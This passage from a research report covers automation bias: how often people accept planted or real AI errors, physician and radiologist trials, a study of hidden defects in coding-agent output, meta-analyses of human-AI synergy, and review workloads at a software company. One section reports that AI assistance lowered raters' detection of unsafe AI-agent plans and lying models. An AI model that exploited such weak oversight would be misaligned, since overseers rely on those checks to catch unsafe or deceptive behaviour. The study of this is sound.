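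The researchers had picked summaries that drastically changed the tone of a review, for example from negative to positive. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four small or older models on 1,000 Amazon reviews and found that such changes were rare. Only 1.4% to 2.2% of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. A change from positive to neutral was more common, at 6% to 7% for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. A typical change of tone would therefore have made the product sound less attractive. The buying experiment shows that a summary can change a decision when its reader has never seen the original. Even a reader who thinks carefully about whether to buy the headset may not know that the reviewer disliked it.

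### From planted errors to daily use

Deliberately including wrong answers helps researchers distinguish people who trust a chatbot for good reasons from people who would accept anything. Shaw and Nave's design does this best because it gave the same people both right and wrong advice, so the researchers could compare how often they followed each. Participants followed most of the wrong advice even though they were free to ignore the chatbot, which is good evidence that being free to reject an answer isn't enough by itself to make people filter out errors.

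The 80% rate at which people accepted wrong answers may not apply to daily use of chatbots, because the AI in these experiments was wrong unusually often. The chatbot in the puzzle experiments was wrong about half the time, four of Beck's seven suggestions were wrong, and nearly all the film answers were wrong. Few people would keep using a product like that. If a chatbot gets five of 100 questions wrong and its user follows four-fifths of the wrong answers, she acts on four mistakes, compared with 40 if it were wrong half the time. But people often check reliable automation less, so she might act on all five. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how many mistakes people make with chatbots, but may well underestimate the share of a chatbot's errors that they fail to catch.

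Even the unreliable chatbot in the first puzzle experiment helped people on average. They scored 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so if it is wrong on a share *w* of the puzzles, their expected score is

71.0 − 39.5 × *w* per cent.

With *w* at one half, this is about 51%, above the 45.8% that people scored alone. The chatbot would have to be wrong on almost 64% of the puzzles before access to it lowered the average score. If it were wrong on 5%, people would score 69%, assuming they followed its advice as often as before. The benefit is so large because most people are bad at these puzzles. A caseworker who already knows that applicants have 30 days to appeal would gain almost nothing from seeing the deadline in a draft, and could be misled if the draft got it wrong.

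How often people accept wrong answers also depends on the questions. Shaw and Nave used wrong answers that people find tempting, and Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions that their model couldn't answer and most people couldn't check from memory. Other errors may be obvious, such as a recipe that calls for a cup of salt. In Beck's experiment, where the evidence was on the screen and people only had to check, they caught about four in five of the simpler errors. An acceptance rate for "AI errors" would therefore mean little without a description of the errors.

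Neither the puzzle study nor the film study had a group that received the same wrong answers from a person or a website. People might have followed those answers just as often, so the results can't show that AI is more likely than other sources to make people stop thinking. The results also come from single sessions, so they can't show whether people become more or less careful after months of use.

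The sums of money were tiny, and people might take more care over a medical or legal question if the loss would be their own. But when a caseworker fails to notice that a deadline is wrong, the applicant suffers most of the harm.

Her experience of the work gives her an advantage over most of these participants. If she has written hundreds of refusal letters, she may recognise 60 days as wrong without looking it up, but experiments with the public can't show how often she would.

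## Trials with physicians, programmers and other skilled workers

Doctors and programmers know much more about the outputs they review than participants in the puzzle and film experiments did, and some have taken courses on how AI systems fail. Trials with them test how much this knowledge helps people reject wrong outputs.

### Doctors who had studied AI's mistakes

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025, *Trust or Verify*) ran a randomised trial of automation bias from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

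*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. Half of them got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three physicians, who didn't know which group a doctor was in, then graded each doctor's list of likely diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

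| | Sound advice in all six cases | Flawed advice in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points.

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation because they cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the average loss there was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others lost nothing, doctors who consulted it lost an average of about 40 points per case with an error. Both figures are rough, because a doctor who spotted one error may also have become more suspicious of the sound advice.

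Every doctor had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show how much the training helped. Wrong advice still caused substantial harm despite the training, even though the doctors were free to ignore it.

### Whether access helps overall

Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether access to it made the doctors better or worse overall. An earlier trial led by Qazi, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included a group without AI. The 58 doctors who completed it had also taken AI training. Those with access to the model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, and both groups took about as long per case.

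The 42.6% score from the earlier trial can't serve as a baseline for the later one. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 71.4% in the earlier trial and 84.9% in the later one, so the doctors, the cases or both probably differed. The gap between 42.6% and 73.3% therefore doesn't show that even flawed advice helps.

A better way to measure the harm is to have the same clinicians work with and without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes one such study, in which Jabbour and colleagues showed 572 clinicians nine cases of acute respiratory failure between April 2022 and January 2023. The clinicians judged the first two cases without help. In later cases, they saw predictions, some of them systematically biased, from an AI model that was not a language model.

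According to McKnight's Senior Living, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. If those effects held in practice, using the AI would lower accuracy overall once about a fifth of its predictions were as bad as the biased model's. Explanations made little difference, as accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when they accompanied the biased predictions.

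The doctors in Qazi's earlier trial gained 27.5 points after adjustment. Like the people in the puzzle experiments, they could therefore have tolerated many more errors before access made them worse off. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they could have gained even more. Still, the doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. He said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed.

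A doctor who simply copied ChatGPT would therefore have beaten the average doctor in the earlier trial, but would have repeated all three planted errors in the later one. In a hospital, she wouldn't know which situation she was in. The most obvious way she could find out is by using her own medical knowledge, and radiologists have tested how well this works at different stages of a career.

### Radiologists at different stages of their careers

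*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

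The closest recent equivalent with a language model is *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026), in which 20 radiology residents assessed 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked and edited them. Each case came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and an interpretation, which were right in one version and wrong in the other. Each resident saw only one version of a case and recommended the next step, such as a biopsy or annual screening.

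| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: first three years of residency | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but by very different amounts. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study lost 37 points, while fourth- and fifth-year residents in the other study, who were still in training, lost almost nothing.

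The tasks probably explain much of this difference. Dratsch's readers had to interpret images, whereas the residents read written descriptions of them. The wrong risk estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points, so someone who knew what the described findings usually mean could easily spot them. The senior residents did notice the errors. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 5 when it was right to 1 when it was wrong. Among the junior residents, it fell only from 4 to 3.

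The juniors' errors could have been dangerous. In malignant cases, they recommended the correct next step 92% of the time when the AI was right, but only 48% of the time when it rated the risk too low. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only ten residents and there were no real patients, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

Unlike the previous two studies, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) measured how readers did without AI, and it used real mistakes by commercial software instead of planted ones. Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read every scan twice, once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked a normal blood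 vessel as an aneurysm.

Without the software, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at these spots in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings with and without the software.

But the software also helped the least experienced readers most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. The most experienced readers already found 94% alone, so they had little to gain. A hospital that gave the software only to specialists, because they are hardest to mislead, would miss most of the benefit.

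Kim's experienced readers may have resisted the AI's errors better than Dratsch's because the errors were of a different kind. A false alarm points to a particular spot, where a specialist can look and see a normal vessel. When the AI misses something, nothing draws her attention to it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a later study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less at those cases, which gave them less chance to use their skill in recognising tumours.

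Experts may also have reasons not to act on their own judgement. Two radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Their reports would then show overreliance although they had judged the scan correctly.

### Hidden defects in an agent's code

Programmers leave a record of what they read, run and change, so researchers can follow their checking step by step. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people working with an AI coding agent, a system that writes and edits programs on request. The participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python, but didn't have to be professional programmers.

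The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said of an AI system, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". Others described staying busy without evaluating anything, for example by repeatedly telling an agent that something didn't work and asking for a fix.

In the main study, each participant had the agent write six short functions. Two were correct. Two had an obvious fault that made them fail an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. The other two had a hidden defect but passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functionality and that a pass did not guarantee correct code.

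One function was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers used such differences to determine how far each participant got with each hidden defect. They had usable results for 71 tasks.

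| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Why others went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Any check beyond the required one | 65 | In 6 tasks, the participant relied on the automatic check alone |
| A check relevant to what the function had to do | 40 | In 23, the checks were too general |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | In 5, the participant tested for a different problem |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 | In 5, the participant misread the evidence |
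| Repair | 26 | In 4, the participant's repair did not succeed |

Participants repaired two more defects by other routes, which makes 28 of 71, or 39%.

Participants did some extra checking in 37 of the 43 failures, but in 23 of those they did something like rerun an old example or ask the agent to "check" its work. An office that counted checks would record these 23 as careful reviews. In another nine failures, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but either misread it or couldn't fix the code.

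Participants rarely knew that they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had repaired the defect, so a manager couldn't have used these ratings to decide which code needed further review.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful. Sixteen participants caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than people who gave themselves low ratings. The ratings can therefore help compare how thoroughly one person checked different tasks, but not how thoroughly different people checked.

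Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't measure checking alone. They spent 62% of the time without typing when they succeeded and 43% when they failed. Reading and thinking may look like inactivity in a log, which would make keystroke counts a poor measure of care.

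The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants caught the missing refunds. Only one of 12 noticed that a function meant to merge overlapping gym classes also merged classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The task was short, and one participant said the low stakes hadn't seemed to justify more effort. Professional developers who have to maintain the code might check more carefully, but they also review much larger programs.

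### Vigilance after a failure

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had really performed. Participants repaired 51% of hidden defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checks equally often in both halves (in about 91% of tasks), but became much better at recognising defects. Feedback may have taught them what kind of defect to look for, although practice with the interface could also have helped.

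An obvious failure may make people more careful for a while, though Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the evidence only suggestive. Participants repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This would fit the older finding that people relax when automation works well, but the 11 tasks came from six people, and the two groups had partly different tasks. Overall, participants caught 39% of the hidden defects before the obvious failure and 40% of those after it.

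### When a better AI makes experts less careful

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), the management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs. Some got recommendations from an algorithm whose accuracy he varied. Recruiters with the more accurate algorithm spent less time on the CVs and assessed the candidates less accurately than recruiters with the weaker one. This effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

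This finding is compatible with the radiology studies, even though experience protected people there. An experienced recruiter has more judgement to contribute, so more is lost when she stops using it. Whether she uses it may depend on how good she thinks the algorithm is. The radiology studies ran for 15 to 50 cases and gave readers little else to do, which may have helped specialists keep using their skill.

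*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with access to it finished about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers designed another task that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong. Consultants had to make a business recommendation based on a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the notes changed what the figures meant. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower on average among those with AI.

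GPT-4 is out of date, and a current model might solve that business case easily. The study is still relevant because the consultants couldn't tell from the task whether GPT-4 could handle it. Bengio and colleagues described leading systems as still jagged in 2026, so a consultant today faces the same uncertainty, though about different tasks.

### Knowledge of the field, AI training and practice with AI

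Knowledge of the field is the best-supported protection against wrong outputs. In Dissanayake's study, beginners repaired 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI outputs more often. The protection is far from complete, since the advanced programmers still missed 43% of the defects. Dissanayake's study also included only seven advanced programmers.

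Researchers cannot randomly assign experience, so other differences between juniors and seniors could contribute to the seniors' advantage. It is also unclear what the seniors do differently. They may check more carefully, or they may already know the answer and notice that the AI's is different. In the second case, their advantage would disappear with an unfamiliar problem. For example, an experienced caseworker might do no better than a new colleague with a benefit that neither of them knows.

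An expert may also resist wrong advice because she dismisses any advice that conflicts with her first impression. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't distinguish this from careful re-evaluation. She would do well in a trial where the AI is wrong whenever she disagrees with it, but in practice she would also reject correct advice when her first impression was wrong. The doctors in Qazi's earlier trial, who scored lower than the model they could consult, may have rejected correct advice in this way, or may not have consulted the model enough.

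The evidence that AI training helps is much weaker. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians and found almost no benefit from access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The doctors in Pakistan, who had taken a course, gained 27.5 points. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work as suggesting that AI support may help more when combined with AI training.

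This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the course. The doctors in Pakistan scored 43% without AI, compared with 74% for Goh's physicians, so they had much more room to improve. Both groups in the Pakistani trial had taken the course and only one had the model, so the 27.5-point difference measures the effect of access to the model. Training also can't be the only way to benefit from a model. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in another trial, with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 did significantly better on decisions about managing patients.

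Dell'Acqua's trial with consultants is a more direct test, because it randomly assigned some of those with GPT-4 to get a short introduction to writing prompts. On the task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, about 60% of this group were right, compared with about 70% of those who had GPT-4 but no introduction. People can evidently learn to get more out of a model without learning when to reject its answers, and such training may make them more willing to use it where it fails. A course like Qazi's, which also covered critical evaluation, might do better, but showing this would require a trial that gives wrong advice to both trained and untrained doctors.

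People who have been taught about AI's limits may notice that it changed their minds without being able to tell whether the change was for the better. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Students with the weakest initial rankings improved most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the other students did.

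Practice with AI tools seems to do the least to help people catch AI's mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between experience with AI agents and catching hidden defects. People who often delegated tasks to AI were no more thorough than people who rarely did. With only 36 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. But ordinary use may teach people little about hidden defects, because code that passes its tests looks successful whether or not it is correct.

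Heavy use of AI might even reduce the knowledge that protects people. One of the 12 users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" from generating everything with AI. A single remark can't show how common this is, but if it is common, an office that relies on experienced caseworkers to catch wrong deadlines would also have to ensure that new caseworkers write enough letters themselves to learn the rules.

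## Pooled studies: whether human review improves the result

An office that wants its caseworkers to review AI drafts needs to know how accurate the drafts are without review. Many trials didn't measure this, because they only compared people who had AI with people who didn't. A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments, can estimate it if enough of those experiments also tested the AI alone.

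### Augmentation and synergy

Let H be the average score of people working alone, A the score of the AI alone and P the score of people working with the AI.

- Augmentation means that P is higher than H.
- Synergy means that P is higher than both H and A.

The doctors in Qazi's earlier trial showed augmentation without synergy, because they scored higher with the model than without it, but the model scored higher still by itself. Augmentation is the relevant standard when the law requires a person to decide. If an office wants human review in order to make its letters more accurate, it needs synergy. Without synergy, it would get more letters right by using either the person or the model alone, whichever is more accurate.

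Experiments measure performance in different units, such as diagnoses, minutes or marks out of seven. To compare them, researchers use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary), with a small correction for studies with few participants. Suppose caseworkers get an average of 75 deadlines in 100 right alone and 80 with the AI, and the standard deviation is 10. Then g is about 0.5. If the AI alone gets 84 right, g for caseworkers with the AI compared with the AI alone is about −0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

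### The 2024 and 2026 results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest early synthesis, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI systems were not generative. In more than 95% of cases, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision.

In October 2026, the same researchers published a new analysis limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It drew on 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. The table gives the average effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each effect size comes from one comparison, and an experiment can include several comparisons.

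| | 2024, mostly not generative AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), 370 effect sizes | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), 1,955 effect sizes |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), 370 effect sizes | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), 171 effect sizes |

In both analyses, AI helped people on average, but people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The evidence for the loss is much more limited in the 2026 analysis, because only 54 of its 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The two 2026 averages therefore come from largely different experiments, so it would be wrong to conclude that the same people gained 0.53 and lost 0.35.

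### Why a veto can lower accuracy

A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows how a person can gain from an AI and still make its results worse. Suppose a caseworker sees every draft and either follows it or overrides it. The share of letters that end up right is

a(1 − x) + (1 − a)yr

where

- a is the AI's accuracy
- x is the share of right answers that she overrides
- y is the share of wrong answers that she overrides
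- r is the share of those replacements that are right.

Let the AI be right 90% of the time. The caseworker overrides 7% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and 75% of her replacements for the wrong ones are right. (These three rates are close to what Shaw and Nave observed in their puzzle experiments.) The result is

0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.852

or about 85%. If she would get 75% right alone, the AI has improved her work by ten points, but she has reduced the AI's accuracy by five.

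In 1,000 letters, the AI gets 900 deadlines right and she spoils 63 of them. It gets 100 wrong, of which she overrides 20 and corrects 15. To break even, her corrections would have to equal the letters she spoils:

(1 − a)yr = ax, so y = 0.063 ÷ 0.075 = 0.84

To break even, she would have to override 84% of the wrong deadlines instead of 20%. If she still overrode only 20% of them, she could break even by overriding no more than 1.7% of the right ones.

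A more accurate AI is harder for her to improve on. If it were right 99% of the time, only ten letters in 1,000 would need correcting, and she would spoil about 69 of the others. Even if she caught all ten errors, she would lower the AI's accuracy unless she also overrode fewer right answers. She would do less harm with a weaker AI, but at these rates she would improve on it only if it was right less than about 68% of the time, and then she would do better working alone. So if her rates stayed the same, there would be no synergy with any AI.

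Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the two sides of this balance on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. They define the "opportunity" as the share of questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong, and the "risk" as the reverse. These correspond to (1 − a)yr and ax in the formula. Groups of three paid raters, voting without seeing the AI's answers, got 62.5% of the questions right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3% right. The opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

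People lost much of this opportunity when they saw the AI's suggestions. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. On questions Sonnet got wrong, groups with suggestions were 20.6% accurate, while groups without them were 36.7% accurate. On questions it got right, groups with suggestions did 7.3 points better. For two of the eight question sets, Shi and colleagues also looked at cases where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right. Raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set and 16% on the other. The comparison between conditions is observational, so other differences between them may have contributed.

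### When the pair does better

The 2024 analysis found that people working with AI did better than people alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same kind of participants, the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time for both of the tasks below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
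|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. In the formula, such people would have a higher y and r and a lower x. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments they pooled generally did not measure these rates.

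*AutoAnalysis* reports a related pattern for augmentation. People using generative AI gained a lot when the AI was stronger than they were, but not when they were stronger. The two results are compatible because a caseworker who is weaker than the system can gain a lot from it while adding little to it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for people who use the AI's advice imperfectly. The person and the AI together can do better than either alone only when the AI is accurate enough to help but not so accurate that it does better without the person. This range narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's. A caseworker is therefore most likely to improve the results of a very accurate system if she knows things that aren't in the file.

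Dividing the work also seems to help. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task showed more augmentation and synergy. The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments, with mixed results. In one, an AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passed the rest to a person. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, AI summaries edited by people scored 5.5 out of 7, while summaries that people wrote alone scored 5.8.

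In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) split the checking of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini between a fact-checking AI and paid human raters. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, against 75.1% for an average rater. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. When the researchers used the raters' vote for these 280 and the AI's answer for the rest, so that raters could not overturn its more confident answers, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the raters also saw the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict.

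Sending an AI's less confident answers to people works only if its confidence is a good guide to its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini on harder questions, including science problems and the detection of deception. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The method raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, although people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and forms of help. On average, even the best rule in each case did 0.3 points worse than the people or the AI, whichever was better.

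Results on explanations are less clear. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. This doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because scores will also rise if an explanation simply persuades people to follow an AI that performs better than they do more often.

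Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they had both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its 95% interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). No study had randomly varied the feedback, so other features of those experiments may explain the difference. Still, participants who never find out when the AI was wrong have little chance to learn when to override it, so the pooled averages may underestimate how well people do when they find out.

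### How far to trust the averages

The experiments' results vary far more than chance would produce. In the 2026 analysis, differences other than sampling error account for about 93% of the variation in augmentation and 94% of the variation in synergy, so the average of −0.35 poorly predicts the result in any particular office. The average loss is fairly robust, though it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight experiments that fit the overall pattern worst. Choosing the better partner after seeing the scores may also exaggerate the loss slightly, because part of that partner's lead may be luck.

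The estimated gain over people alone may be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish small studies mainly if they succeed. One statistical correction found no missing studies, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this isn't conclusive. They also describe their findings about relative ability, division of labour and explanations as exploratory. They tested many characteristics one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and these characteristics often occur together. For instance, experiments that divide the work may also use different tasks from those that don't.

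AI agents did most of the work for the 2026 analysis. They screened 15,495 records, read the papers that looked suitable and extracted the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company check another 30. That model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-paper decisions, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But even if a check of 30 papers finds no errors, nearly one in ten papers could still contain one, and the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. The researchers call their checks a "sanity check" and want larger independent audits. In effect, they supervised their agents from over the loop, sampling the output instead of approving each figure.

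### What follows for the final judgement

Where the AI is clearly better than the reviewer, these results weaken the argument that a person should have the final say to correct errors. A manager can't assume that human review is harmless, because the reviewer may make more letters worse than she improves. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that the 2024 figures describe mostly older and simpler systems, but they draw a similar practical conclusion. They would have people set the goals, handle exceptions, evaluate the system and answer for the results, and would openly automate the rest.

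The meta-analyses don't weaken the argument from answerability, because they measure performance on a task, not whether anyone can explain a decision to the person it affects. A caseworker can understand and defend a draft without changing it, so the office can send a letter that is accurate and that somebody can answer for. Her reading may therefore be worth paying for even if she corrects nothing.

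Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in fields such as radiology, human review may be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, as long as it prevents rare but very harmful errors. In the worked example, the caseworker spoils 63 letters and repairs 15. Her review does more good than harm if the average error she repairs is more than 4.2 times as harmful as the average error she introduces. That could easily be true if her own errors lead to a phone call and the ones she repairs would have lost someone an appeal.

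But reviewers don't necessarily catch the most serious errors, and help from an AI can make them worse at it. When Shi's raters judged detailed plans by AI agents, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help. With the two kinds of AI assistance in the study, they recognised 81.2% and 84.9%, though they got better at recognising safe plans. An office that keeps reviewers to prevent rare disasters would have to count the disasters they prevent separately, because overall accuracy could rise while that number falls.

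## Records of real use and surveys of workers

Most experiments last an hour or two, and the participants know they are being studied. Records of ordinary work cover months, when people also have other things to do. Software companies have some of the most detailed records, because programmers' tools log who proposed each change to a program, who reviewed it and what the reviewer wrote.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

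In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

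The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI use probably doesn't explain the whole increase. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues in the same months, they estimated that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

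The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times what it had been. On average, each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
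| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew more than these shares suggest, because the total number of pull requests also rose. Before the increase, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By the end, the company had about 310 pull requests for every 100 it had before, and roughly 99 of those 310 had no human review, nine times as many as before.

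The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of attention and dealt with the extra work by approving it. A silent approval doesn't prove carelessness, though, because a caseworker who looks up the deadline, finds it correct and signs the letter also leaves no comment.

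The developers' colleagues don't seem to have reviewed AI-written code more leniently. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for their size. Those the company had labelled AI-authored were just as likely as the others to get a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Human review therefore seems to have declined because there was too much to review, and because the company moved much of the work to automated reviewers. Late in the study, the company also began letting software approve some changes. That was a management decision, so the fall from 89% to 68% can't be read as a measure of individual complacency.

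### Why flat revert rates don't prove sound review

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo changes already merged, fell slightly, and the share that reviewers allowed to be merged stayed about the same. One might expect more reverts if reviewers were missing more defects.

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows why this is weak evidence of good review. The revert rate is

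d × n × u

where

- d is the share of merged changes that contain a serious defect
- n is the share of those defects that somebody notices
- u is the share of noticed defects that programmers deal with by reverting the change.

Suppose that 2% of changes are defective and people notice half of the defects. Later, 4% are defective and people notice a quarter. If u stays the same, so does the revert rate, but the share of changes with an unnoticed defect rises from 1% to 3%. This could happen if reviewers who read less of the code also know less about how it should behave. A billing function that ignores refunds, like the one in Dissanayake's trial, might run for months before a customer complained.

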